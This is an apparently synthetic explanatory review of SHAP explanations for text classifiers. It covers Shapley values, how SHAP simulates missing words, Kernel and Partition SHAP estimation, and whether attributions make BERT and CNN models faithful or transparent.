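# SHAP explanations of transformer and CNN text classifiers: findings from emotion, news and sentiment tasks

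## Text classifiers, Shapley values and the meaning of transparency

A text classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, anger or sadness for a social media post, or biased or unbiased for a sentence from the news. Many classifiers are now neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and it is not obvious from them why a review was labeled negative. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used method for explaining such a result after the fact. It gives each word, or piece of a word, an attribution, which is a signed number showing how far and in which direction that word moved the classifier's score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapting a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

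Papers that apply SHAP to sentiment, emotion and news classifiers often report that SHAP made the model more transparent. To judge that conclusion, readers need to know what a classifier computes, what SHAP attributions are, and what "transparent" could mean.

### How a text becomes a score

A classifier takes its input as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The language model in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words usually have their own token. Rarer words are split into several, which makes the model more robust to words absent from its training data, according to *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization* (2023). SHAP produces a number for each token, so the numbers for a split word have to be combined to score the whole word. Ghosh (2025) added them up in *Explaining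 News Bias Detection*, which compares two news classifiers.

BERT is a transformer, a kind of neural network that repeatedly updates its representation of each token using the other tokens. In the smaller version, BERT-base, each token starts as a list of 768 numbers, the sum of one list for the token itself, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. Twelve layers then update these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes a weighted share of the other tokens' lists, from both left and right, into each token's list, so "good" after "not" ends up with different numbers from "good" after "very". A special classification token sits in front of the text, and its list at the last layer represents the whole text. Multiplying that list by one row of weights per label gives one raw score per label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence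 that this list drops useful information held by other tokens and earlier layers.

Devlin and colleagues first pre-trained BERT, mainly to predict hidden tokens in books and Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned all its parameters on labelled examples of each target task. For a two-label sentiment task, fine-tuning adds only 1,536 new weights (two rows of 768) to a network of about 110 million parameters, so nearly all the parameters that produce a sentiment score were first trained on a task unrelated to sentiment. RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which appear in many SHAP studies, are variants of BERT.

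A convolutional neural network, or CNN, works in fewer steps. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) tested a version that turns each word into a list of 300 numbers learned beforehand from Google News. A filter, which is a set of weights, slides along the sentence and computes one number for every window of three, four or five neighbouring words. The network keeps only the highest number from each filter. Kim used 300 filters, so a sentence of any length becomes 300 numbers, and a last layer computes the label scores from those. A filter can respond to "not good" as a unit, but no filter spans a "not" and a "good" that are ten words apart. Training also changes the words' numbers. Before training on sentiment, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words fill the same slots in a sentence; afterwards it was "terrible".

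Two functions turn raw scores into probabilities. Softmax suits mutually exclusive labels. It raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities sum to 1 and one can rise only if others fall. Sigmoid suits labels that can occur together, because it converts each raw score *z* separately, using 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). *NepEMO* (2025), a study of Nepali Reddit posts, has both kinds of label. Each post has exactly one of three sentiments but can express several of five emotions, so each emotion gets its own sigmoid and counts as present if its probability is above a threshold such as 0.5. *GoEmotions* (2020) likewise trained BERT with a sigmoid loss for its emotion labels.

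The log-odds of a label is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it applies to the probability that it does not. For a sigmoid output, this is the raw score, and for two softmax labels, it is the difference between their raw scores. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 percent, log-odds of 2 to 88 percent, and log-odds of −1.5 to 18 percent.

### The Shapley value

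In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff that several players earn together. If the players join one at a time, each player's marginal contribution is the change in the payoff when that player joins. This change usually depends on who has already joined, so the rule credits each player with their average marginal contribution over every possible order of joining, called the Shapley value.

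For a text classifier the players are the tokens, and the payoff *v*(*S*) is the classifier's score when only the tokens in the set *S* are present. In a text whose full set of tokens *F* has *p* members, the Shapley value of token *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of tokens in *S*. The difference on the right is the marginal contribution of *i* to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all token orderings in which exactly the tokens of *S* come before *i*.

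Take the text "not good film" and an invented classifier whose output is the log-odds of positive sentiment. Let the score be 0 for the empty text, 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −1.5 for "not" with "good", and let "film" change nothing. Three tokens can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | "not" adds | "good" adds | "film" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| not, film, good | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
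| film, not, good | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| good, not, film | −3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−2** | **0.5** | **0** |

Adding "not" lowers the score from 0 to −0.5 if "good" has not yet been added, and from 2 to −1.5, a change of −3.5, if it has. Each case covers half of the orders, so the average change is −2. The formula gives the same answer by weighting each set of words that "not" can join. The weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for "good", 1/6 for "film" and 1/3 for "good" with "film", which gives −0.5/3 − 3.5/6 − 0.5/6 − 3.5/3 = −2. The three Shapley values, −2 for "not", 0.5 for "good" and 0 for "film", sum to −1.5, the score of the whole text.

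The positive value for "good" is easy to misread, because deleting "good" from the full text would raise the score from −1.5 to −0.5. The value is positive because in half of the orders "good" is added before "not", so its effect is measured without "not". The value of 0.5 is an average over all the orders, and no single order produces it.

Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, a review of SHAP for language, list four properties of the Shapley value:

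- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty one. Every row of the table sums to −1.5, since each order is a staircase between the same two points, and so the averages do too.
- Symmetry: two tokens that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: a token that never changes the score gets 0, as "film" does.
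- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each token's value is the sum of its values for the two. For a classifier that adds the log-odds of two models, one can explain each model separately and add the attributions.

No other rule for dividing the payoff has all four.

Attributions also have a unit, such as log-odds or probability. Because the sigmoid that converts log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear, attributions cannot be converted one by one from one scale to the other. On the probability scale, the same example gives about −0.41 for "not" and 0.09 for "good", which sum to −0.32, the fall from 50 to 18 percent. The signs and ranking are the same on both scales here, but they can differ when there are more tokens. Ghosh explained softmax probabilities, so that study's numbers are not comparable with attributions in log-odds.

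### What Lundberg and Lee added

Researchers were already explaining predictions with Shapley values before 2017, when Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods have the same form. Each represents a prediction as the sum of a starting amount and one number for each feature that is present. Three of the six were earlier Shapley methods. Another was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of a single input.

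They then proved that only one explanation of this form satisfies three conditions. Local accuracy requires the starting amount and the attributions to add up to the model's actual score. Missingness requires an absent feature to get 0. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution stays the same or grows, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution does not fall. The one explanation that meets all three conditions assigns each feature its Shapley value. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) confusingly calls local accuracy "additivity", although its counterpart among the classical Shapley axioms is efficiency.

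The starting amount is called the base value, and in the worked example it is 0, the score of the empty text. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output before any feature is known. Mosca and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier with a base value of 0.5. Its output for "Sorry! I wish that went better" is 0.29, so the word attributions must sum to −0.21.

This theorem is the usual reason for preferring SHAP to its rivals, but it applies only once the payoff *v* is fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, stresses that the theorem leaves the choice of *v* open and that the choice has consequences. A classifier has no setting for an absent word, so someone has to decide what score "not good film" gets without "good". Two people who simulate absence differently can obtain different attributions, each the unique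 solution to its own game. For all but short texts, the SHAP software must also estimate the Shapley values rather than compute them exactly, since even 20 tokens form more than a million sets.

### One prediction or many

An attribution is a local explanation because it concerns one text and one label. A global explanation summarises many predictions, most often by averaging the absolute attributions of each word so that positive and negative effects do not cancel. Ghosh did this over 237 sentences for one news classifier and 212 for the other, and also kept the signed average to preserve the direction of each word's effect. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, class the SHAP library's waterfall and force plots as local and its bar, beeswarm and summary plots as global.

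Some applied work uses the words differently. *An algorithmic system for arabic fake news detection* presents SHAP as its global method and LIME as its local one, but SHAP values are local and become global only when someone aggregates them. Aggregation can hide how a word's attribution varies between texts. The invented classifier above gives "good" an attribution of 2 in the text "good film" and 0.5 in "not good film", and the mean of 1.25 describes neither. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* likewise notes that in transformers generally, a token's effect on the output depends on its context, which limits how far one can generalise from SHAP values.

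### Plausible or faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that papers on explanation often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination for the judge.

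Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human approval therefore measures plausibility. They name Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and its user study shows why. Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to divide credit in two small invented systems. One was a sickness score of 5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 and 1. The workers' answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another of the six methods.

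That result carries some weight because the study was based on the assumption that participants understood the system they were explaining. Nobody understands a network of 110 million parameters that well. A person who approves when "excellent" is highlighted in a favourable review is comparing the highlight with their own reading of the review. They would approve of the same highlight even if the score had depended mostly on something else.

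Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. A method might, for instance, be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering. Researchers test faithfulness in ways such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as a further quality, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision.

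### Senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and distinguished three senses in which a model could be transparent.

Simulatability is the strictest form of transparency. It requires that a person could use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. BERT plainly fails this test, and so does Kim's CNN, whose filters alone contain 360,000 weights. Simpler models can fail too. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of film-review classifiers, includes a linear model with up to 10,000 word and phrase features, and Lipton would count a large enough linear model as less transparent than a compact neural network.

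Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In a linear model over words, a weight can represent how strongly a word is associated with a label. In BERT, the tokens are mostly readable, but the 768 numbers that represent each token are not. The Arabic fake-news system computes SHAP attributions for these numbers instead of for words, so a high attribution points to a feature that nobody can read.

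Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. One can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but no such guarantee exists for deep networks. Later papers use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully inspected, a definition that a BERT model with published weights arguably meets. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as levels, so a simulatable model must also have the other two properties. Whether a classifier counts as transparent can therefore depend on the definition used.

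Lipton contrasts all three with post-hoc explanation, which extracts information from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works. Lipton's examples include LIME, and SHAP, which appeared a year later, is also a post-hoc method. Post-hoc explanation has a practical advantage because it doesn't require giving up accuracy. Shanto and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier, for example, labelled 93.0 percent of reviews correctly, against 89.6 percent for their linear support vector machine. But Lipton warns that methods tuned to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading explanations, and asks authors to state the purpose of a post-hoc explanation and show that it achieves that purpose.

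Applied papers often take high SHAP attributions for certain words to show that the model relies on those words, and conclude that its decision process is transparent, without remarking on either step. Shanto and colleagues used SHAP to achieve "Model transparency", found that words such as "excellent", "captivating" and "boring" contributed to the predictions, and concluded that the model was now "comparatively more transparent". *Explainable AI for sentiment analysis of human metapneumovirus (HMPV) using XLNet* and *An innovative 3D attention mechanism for multi-label emotion classification* also give transparency as a reason for using SHAP, in similar terms. Ghosh suggests, based on a list of top-ranked words, that a classifier "relies heavily on loaded language".

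Attributions show which words a classifier relies on only if they are faithful, and the Shapley properties do not guarantee this. They govern how the payoff is divided, whatever the payoff is. Even a faithful list of influential words would not make a classifier transparent in any of Lipton's three senses, which all require more. A defender of these papers could answer that "transparent" here means only that a reader can see which words counted. That is a reasonable thing to want from a classifier, but the claim then depends entirely on faithfulness. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) makes a more cautious claim. It uses SHAP and LIME to highlight evidence for human reviewers, but presents the explanations as "diagnostic aids rather than a causal account" because nobody had measured their fidelity or usefulness.

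## How SHAP removes words and estimates their contributions

An exact Shapley value depends on the classifier's score for every subset of a text's tokens, and a 24-token text has about 16.8 million subsets. At 1,000 scores a second, scoring them all would take more than four and a half hours, and each additional token doubles the time. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) treats exact values as intractable from about 100 features, which is no more than a paragraph of text. SHAP software therefore estimates the attributions from the scores of a few hundred or a few thousand altered copies of the text, which requires a way to represent missing words.

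### Ways of simulating absence

For "not good film" without "good", the main options are these:

| Method | What the classifier receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "not film" | Later words move forward, and separated words become neighbours |
| Mask token | "not", a mask token, "film" | Examples used in fine-tuning contain no mask tokens |
| Ellipsis | "not ... film" | An ellipsis is real punctuation and can carry meaning |
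| Unknown-word token | "not", the token for a word outside the vocabulary, "film" | The token signals a rare word, not a missing one |
| Padding token | "not", a padding token, "film" | Padding normally fills the space outside a text |
| Background text | "not the film", "not Tuesday film" and so on, with the scores averaged | Many of the combinations are ungrammatical |

By default, the SHAP library replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. According to SHAP's documentation, the text masker can also collapse a run of hidden tokens into a single marker, and it returns one altered text per subset, so SHAP does not average over alternatives.

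The way SHAP masks words can greatly change their estimated contributions. *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example from the SHAP library, explains a DistilBERT classifier of film reviews that gives "I like this movie." log-odds of 5.16 for positive sentiment. Replacing "like this" with two mask tokens lowers the log-odds to 0.60, while replacing it with a single ellipsis lowers them only to 4.22. The marginal contribution of "like this" to the rest of the sentence is therefore 4.56 with the mask tokens and 0.94 with the ellipsis. The example changes both the marker and whether adjacent markers are collapsed into one, so it does not show which change made more difference.

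Background text is the original choice in Kernel SHAP, an estimation method described below. The software fills each gap with values from other examples, scores all the versions and averages the outputs. This is reasonable for a table of patients, where a missing age can come from another patient, but in a text the replacement is whatever token another document happens to contain. With BERT-style models, background texts also contain the separator token that marks the end of a text. Inserting it changes the apparent length of the sentence, and Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022) found in *GrammarSHAP* that the separator itself received a high attribution as a result. Switching to mask tokens removed this artefact and made their explainer 60 times faster.

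Word-based networks already have an unknown-word token, so it is an obvious candidate for replacing removed words, but it may not be neutral. In a negative review from Zhao and colleagues, a phrase about having bought a television, with an unknown word in the middle, has an attribution of −0.34. The other words in the phrase may account for that, but a classifier can learn something from where rare words occur.

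### Texts unlike the training data

A common objection to all these methods is that they produce texts unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A sentiment classifier learns from complete reviews, but a Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of other tokens present, from none to all, so on average about half the text is missing. The score of such a fragment may depend on how the network responds to unfamiliar input, and the attributions then include that response. In the example above, the drop to 0.60 could come from removing "like" or from adding two mask tokens.

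The method in *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) fills gaps with randomly sampled words. The paper acknowledges that the resulting text may be ungrammatical, unintelligible and "completely uninformative".

BERT's pre-training includes mask tokens, but Devlin and colleagues selected only 15 percent of the tokens for prediction, and fine-tuning normally includes no mask tokens. A text with half its words masked is therefore unlike BERT's training data, although a text with one masked word is close to it.

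A more thorough approach fills the gaps with plausible words. This is closer to Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which scores a subset of features by a conditional expectation: the classifier's average output over inputs that contain the known features, weighted by how likely those inputs are. To make this computable, they suggest assuming that features are independent, which is false of words in a sentence. Zhao and colleagues rely on the same assumption and warn that it can work poorly. Kokalj and colleagues plan to use a language model to generate replacements that suit the context and part of speech.

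Plausible replacements have another drawback besides the extra computation. Suppose a classifier responds only to "masterpiece", and a review contains both "Kubrick" and "masterpiece". If "Kubrick" makes a language model more likely to fill the gap with "masterpiece" when that word is removed, then "Kubrick" gets a positive attribution even though the classifier ignores it. Masking avoids this, since a token that never changes the score gets 0. The choice between the two methods depends partly on whether an attribution should measure a word's effect on the classifier or the information the word gives about the classifier's likely output.

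Partition SHAP is the SHAP library's usual method for text. According to the library's documentation, if strongly related features form one group, the group's total credit does not depend on how they behave when the software separates them. For example, if "New" and "York" form a group, separating them can affect their individual scores but not their total. The software must still mask the whole group while leaving other words in place.

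The scores for masked texts are real outputs of the classifier, so the attributions do describe how it responds to those texts. But readers usually want to know how it handles real reviews, and its behavior there may differ. A simple precaution is to repeat the explanation with a second marker and check whether the same words still rank highest. The same problem affects faithfulness tests that delete words.

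### The base value

In the SHAP library's usual text method, the base value is the model's output for a fully masked text. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, which explains a BERT emotion classifier, defines it this way. In Kernel SHAP with background texts, the base value is the model's average prediction over those texts. Papers often describe the base value simply as the model's average prediction, as does a figure caption in the review by Mosca and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee's definition suggests this description, but it is wrong for the library's usual text method.

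The library's examples suggest that the base value is the model's score for a fully masked text rather than an average over a dataset. In the film-review example, the base value is a 43.7 percent probability of positive sentiment for one review and 46.1 percent for another. A dataset average would be the same for every review, but the score of a row of mask tokens can change with the length of the row. In the emotion example, texts of 4, 10 and 21 words all have the same base value for sadness, −1.84 in log-odds. The tokenizer in that example has no mask token, so masking presumably reduced each text to a single ellipsis.

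A base value of 43.7 percent is therefore the classifier's positive score for a row of mask tokens, not the share of reviews that are positive or a neutral starting point. The attributions sum to the difference between this score and the score for the full review. If the classifier leans towards negative on the mask tokens, the attributions for a positive review sum to slightly more than they would from a neutral base value.

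### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, turns the estimation of Shapley values into a regression problem:

1. Draw a sample of subsets and write each one as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for a token that is present.
2. Score the text for each row, with the absent tokens replaced.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the ones and zeros. Its starting amount must equal the score of the empty text, and its coefficients must make up the difference between the empty text and the full one.
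4. Read off the coefficients as the attributions.

The regression does not treat all subsets equally. For a text of *p* tokens, a subset *S* has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p-|S|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every subset included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME uses heuristic weights, so its coefficients generally differ from the Shapley values.

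For a text of three tokens, the formula gives every subset apart from the empty and full ones a weight of 1/3. Applied to "not good film" and the invented classifier from the previous section, the regression looks like this:

| Words present | Classifier's score | Sum of the fitted attributions |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.5 | −2 |
| good | 2 | 0.5 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| not, film | −0.5 | −2 |
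| good, film | 2 | 0.5 |

The fitted attributions are −2, 0.5 and 0, the same as the averages over all six orders. They miss the actual score by 1.5 in four of the six rows, yet no other three numbers that add up to −1.5 have a smaller total squared error. SHAP attributions can therefore be exact Shapley values and still poorly predict the classifier's score when some words are removed.

In longer texts, the weights vary widely. With 24 tokens, a subset containing one token, or all but one, weighs about 700,000 times as much as a subset of 12. The smallest subsets show a word's effect almost alone and the largest show its effect in nearly full context, so sampling can concentrate on the smallest and largest subsets. According to Zhao and colleagues, the usual number of sampled subsets is 2,048 plus twice the number of features, which for 24 tokens is 2,096, or about one in 8,000 possible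 subsets.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether such small samples are good enough. They used a formula with ten input variables, some slightly correlated, which gave 1,024 possible subsets. With 500 subsets the estimates were practically identical to the true values, and with 100 they were off by about 0.05 on average. This accuracy may not carry over to transformers, because the formula was linear, the easiest case for a method that fits a linear model, and a transformer's response to a sentence is far from linear. Zhao and colleagues also calculated that for long texts, with more than 1,000 features, 1,000 subsets capture only 6.6 percent of the total weight. Because the subsets are sampled at random, two runs on the same text can give different attributions.

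### Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP saves time by arranging the tokens in a tree. The software joins neighbouring tokens into pairs, then phrases, then larger pieces until one covers the whole text. It then divides the credit from the top of the tree downwards.

A set of Chinese-language debugging notes on the library's code, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, traces this for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." Leaving aside BERT's special tokens, the tree's first split comes after the exclamation mark. The software scores four versions of the text:

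| Part left unmasked | Probability of positive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.4% | −0.69 |
| "What a great movie!" | 99.98% | 8.45 |
| "if you have no taste." | 4.6% | −3.03 |
| Everything | 99.98% | 8.78 |

The first half adds 9.14 to the score of a fully masked text and 11.81 when the second half is present, so its credit is the average, 10.47. The second half lowers the score by 2.34 on its own but raises it by 0.33 when the first half is present, so its credit is −1.00. The two credits sum to 9.47, the difference between the base value and the full score. The negative credit for "if you have no taste" could suggest that the classifier partly detected the joke, but those words made the prediction slightly more positive in the full sentence.

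The software then splits each half in the same way. It measures every part with its sibling present and absent, in each context inherited from higher up the tree. For a balanced tree, the number of texts to score grows with the square of the number of tokens, whereas scoring every subset would double the number of texts with each added token. For 24 tokens, the software scores hundreds of texts instead of millions.

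Even this can exceed the budget, which was 500 evaluations by default in the versions covered by the notes. The software explores the parts with the largest effects first. When it reaches the limit, it divides any credit still assigned to a group equally among the group's tokens. In the example, "if", "you", "have", "no", "taste" and the full stop each received −0.17, a sixth of the group's −1.00. These equal values don't show that "if" matters as much as "taste", because the software stopped before separating them. An older page of SHAP's documentation, *Partition explainer*, says that the method often leaves credit on groups, and that this is acceptable for text because a stretch of neighbouring words is a sensible unit.

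### How the tree changes the answer

Partition SHAP computes Owen values instead of Shapley values. An Owen value averages only over the orders in which the members of a group join consecutively. When groups are nested, as in a token tree, SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* calls the results "recursive Owen values" or "Winter values".

Suppose "waste of time" adds 1 to a classifier's negative score, but only if all three words are present. If the words are added one at a time, the whole increase of 1 is credited to the last word added. Each word comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value, which is its average contribution across those orders, is 1/3.

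Now let the tree join "waste" and "of" first. Orders in which "time" comes between them drop out, and four remain:

- waste, of, time
- of, waste, time
- time, waste, of
- time, of, waste

"Time" comes last in two of the four orders and gets 1/2, while "waste" and "of" get 1/4 each. If the tree joined "of" and "time" instead, "waste" would get 1/2. The top-ranked word depends on the grouping, although the classifier treats all three words alike.

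The attributions still sum to 1, but the symmetry property no longer holds between tokens in different groups. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem applies to Shapley values, so a paper that explains BERT with Partition SHAP cannot rely on it to justify individual token attributions.

How often this matters depends on the classifier. The tree makes no difference for a linear model, or for any model in which tokens interact only in pairs, because each member of a pair comes last in half of the permitted orders under any tree. That is why grouping leaves the values for "not good film" unchanged. The values can differ only when three or more tokens interact, which the layers of a transformer readily allow. The library's demonstration, on a house-price model with eight features, describes the tree-based values as a good estimate of the Shapley values because the method measures each feature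 both with all the others masked and with all of them present, which bounds the result. In "waste of time" those bounds are 0 and 1, so the tree-based values can still be far from the Shapley values.

The tree joins only neighbouring pieces of text. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification* (2022) argues that this suits human reading habits but may misrepresent a transformer, whose self-attention connects words at any distance. For example, a "not" at the start of a long sentence and the "good" it negates at the end may be joined only near the top of the tree.

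### Scales, subwords and rankings

Another choice is whether to explain probabilities or log-odds, which can change which word appears most influential. The SHAP library's film-review example uses both scales for the same two reviews. The classifier gives one review a 98 percent probability of being positive. On the probability scale, the attribution with the largest magnitude in that review is 0.164, for "Worth", a word of praise. On the log-odds scale, it is −1.74, for "but", which counts against the prediction, followed by −1.31 for "nothing".

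This happens because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Moving from log-odds of 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while moving from 2 to 4 adds only 10. The library's wrapper for transformer classifiers uses probabilities unless the user asks for log-odds, and the explanation toolkit ferret also uses probabilities. By the efficiency property, attributions add up to the model's output on either scale, although the film-review example gives this as a reason to recommend log-odds. A better reason is that equal pieces of evidence then count equally, whatever the score. Probabilities are easier to read, and either scale is defensible if the paper names it.

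Adding up the attributions of a word's subwords preserves the total, unlike averaging them or taking the largest. But the sum generally differs from what the word would have received as a single player. In the "waste of time" example, the Shapley values of "waste" and "of" sum to 2/3, whereas a merged token "waste of" would get 1/2, since it would share the credit equally with "time". Using a tree that keeps a word's pieces in one group avoids this discrepancy, as does masking whole words.

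The library's text plot also uses a grouping threshold to merge neighbouring tokens into one block if their separate effects are small enough. In the film-review example, "characters cannot be overcome with" appears as one block with a single number.

In a global ranking, the mean of a word's signed SHAP values shows which label it pushes predictions towards overall, and the mean of their absolute values shows how strongly it affects predictions. Neither accounts for how often the word occurs. Summing the values over all texts favours common words, while averaging them per occurrence favours rare ones.

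Zhao and colleagues object to summing absolute attributions because a phrase with one very high value can outrank phrases that matter regularly. They instead rank the phrases within each text and keep the top *k*. In one of their scoring rules, a phrase earns 1 point for first place, and the points fall in equal steps to 1/*k* for last place. The rule adds *k* to the number of times the phrase appears in the top *k*, then divides the phrase's total points by that sum, which penalises rare phrases. With *k* = 5, a phrase that came first once scores 0.17, and one that came first three times and second twice scores 0.46. The method discards the size of the effects, so a phrase that narrowly ranks first in one review earns as many points as a phrase that ranks first by a wide margin in another.

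### Adaptations to CNNs, BERT and syntax

Zhao and colleagues developed CNN SHAP for convolutional networks. They knew of no theory for converting attributions for the numbers that represent a word into an attribution for the word, so they used the step where the network keeps only the highest number from each filter. That number comes from a particular window of words, so CNN SHAP can assign the filter's attribution to the phrase in that window.

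Their network classified Amazon reviews of electronics and had 150 filters, 50 each for windows of one, two and three words. The filters were the players, so there were only 150 however long the review was. Kernel SHAP computed the filters' attributions from the last layer alone, without masking any text. Several filters often respond to the same phrase or overlapping ones, so the method merges these phrases and adds their attributions. In one positive review, "extremely pleased", "am extremely pleased" and similar fragments became "am extremely pleased with", with a combined attribution of 3.75.

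Some attributions exceed 1, so they must be on the scale of the raw score rather than the probability. The network's last layer is linear on that scale. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is exactly its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, so the sampling in Kernel SHAP was apparently unnecessary here.

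The method's explanations are also limited because it takes as given which phrase scored highest on each filter. Deleting "extremely pleased" from the review would make the filter pass on the value for its second-highest-scoring phrase, so the attribution does not predict the effect of the deletion. Some of the phrases are hard to interpret, such as "a digital channel" at −0.27 and "rca", a brand name, at 0.25. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a CNN could stand in for a more complex classifier and be explained with CNN SHAP, but they leave testing this to future work.

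TransSHAP, from Kokalj and colleagues, adapts Kernel SHAP to BERT. Kernel SHAP takes a table of numbers as input, and BERT's tokenizer splits words into pieces that are awkward to explain. TransSHAP therefore divides a tweet into whole words and gives each a number. Kernel SHAP alters the text at the word level before BERT's tokenizer splits it, so each word receives one attribution without adding up those of its pieces. The classifier in their demonstration sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral with 66.6 percent accuracy.

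TransSHAP's other contribution is a bar chart that keeps the words in their original order. Kokalj and colleagues showed 38 people, mostly researchers and doctoral students with some experience of classifiers, one example visualized by LIME, SHAP and TransSHAP. TransSHAP scored highest for layout, with 3.66 out of 5 compared with 3.13 for LIME and 2.42 for SHAP, but in the overall ranking 54.3 percent preferred LIME, 40.0 percent TransSHAP and 5.7 percent SHAP. The survey did not test whether any of the visualizations was faithful, and TransSHAP gets its attributions from SHAP in any case.

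GrammarSHAP replaces the library's token tree with the grammatical structure of the sentence. A parser identifies phrases at several levels, from single words to whole sentences, and the method runs a version of Kernel SHAP at each level with every phrase as one player. In *GrammarSHAP*, Mosca and colleagues applied it to DistilBERT sentiment classifiers. After inspecting examples, they judged that it picked out positive and negative passages within a review more finely than Partition SHAP did, but they say quantitative tests are still needed. As with merged subwords, a phrase's value at one level need not equal the sum of its words' values at the level below, whereas Partition SHAP's credits add up from level to level.

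### Running costs

Nearly all of SHAP's computing time goes to running the classifier on altered texts. For a text of 24 tokens, Kernel SHAP uses 2,096 subsets of the tokens. With a background of 100 texts, this takes 209,600 runs, because each subset must be scored with each background text. Replacing the removed tokens with mask tokens instead takes only 2,096 runs.

Mosca and colleagues timed three methods in *GrammarSHAP* on a laptop with a modest graphics card, using 20 reviews and review sentences. Partition SHAP took 2 seconds per explanation on average, and GrammarSHAP took about 3 minutes. Kernel SHAP, with word values summed into phrases, took almost an hour. In the library's film-review example, Partition SHAP took about 8 seconds per review for 20 reviews cut to 500 characters. At that rate, 25,000 reviews would take more than two days, which may be one reason global rankings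 in applied papers often cover a few hundred texts.

A large language model can also classify text when prompted for a label. The score is the probability it assigns to that label as the next word. SHAP works as before, but every altered text has to pass through a network with billions of parameters, and long documents add thousands of tokens. Researchers also have to decide whether to treat the prompt's instructions as players or keep them in every altered text.

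*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) reports computing times for Shapley explanations, though for answering questions from retrieved documents rather than for classification. With T5-XXL, a language model of about 11 billion parameters, ordinary sampling of Shapley values took 20.3 hours for token-level explanations. Working down from passages to sentences to words, and skipping branches with little influence, reduced this to as little as 1.96 hours. Adding a technique that guesses the model's answer from its earlier answers reduced it further, to 1.10 hours. The guessing helps mainly when the model writes several words, so a classifier that outputs a single label would gain mostly from the hierarchy. The hierarchical method's values have the properties of tree-based values described above, and words in a skipped passage get no separate attributions.

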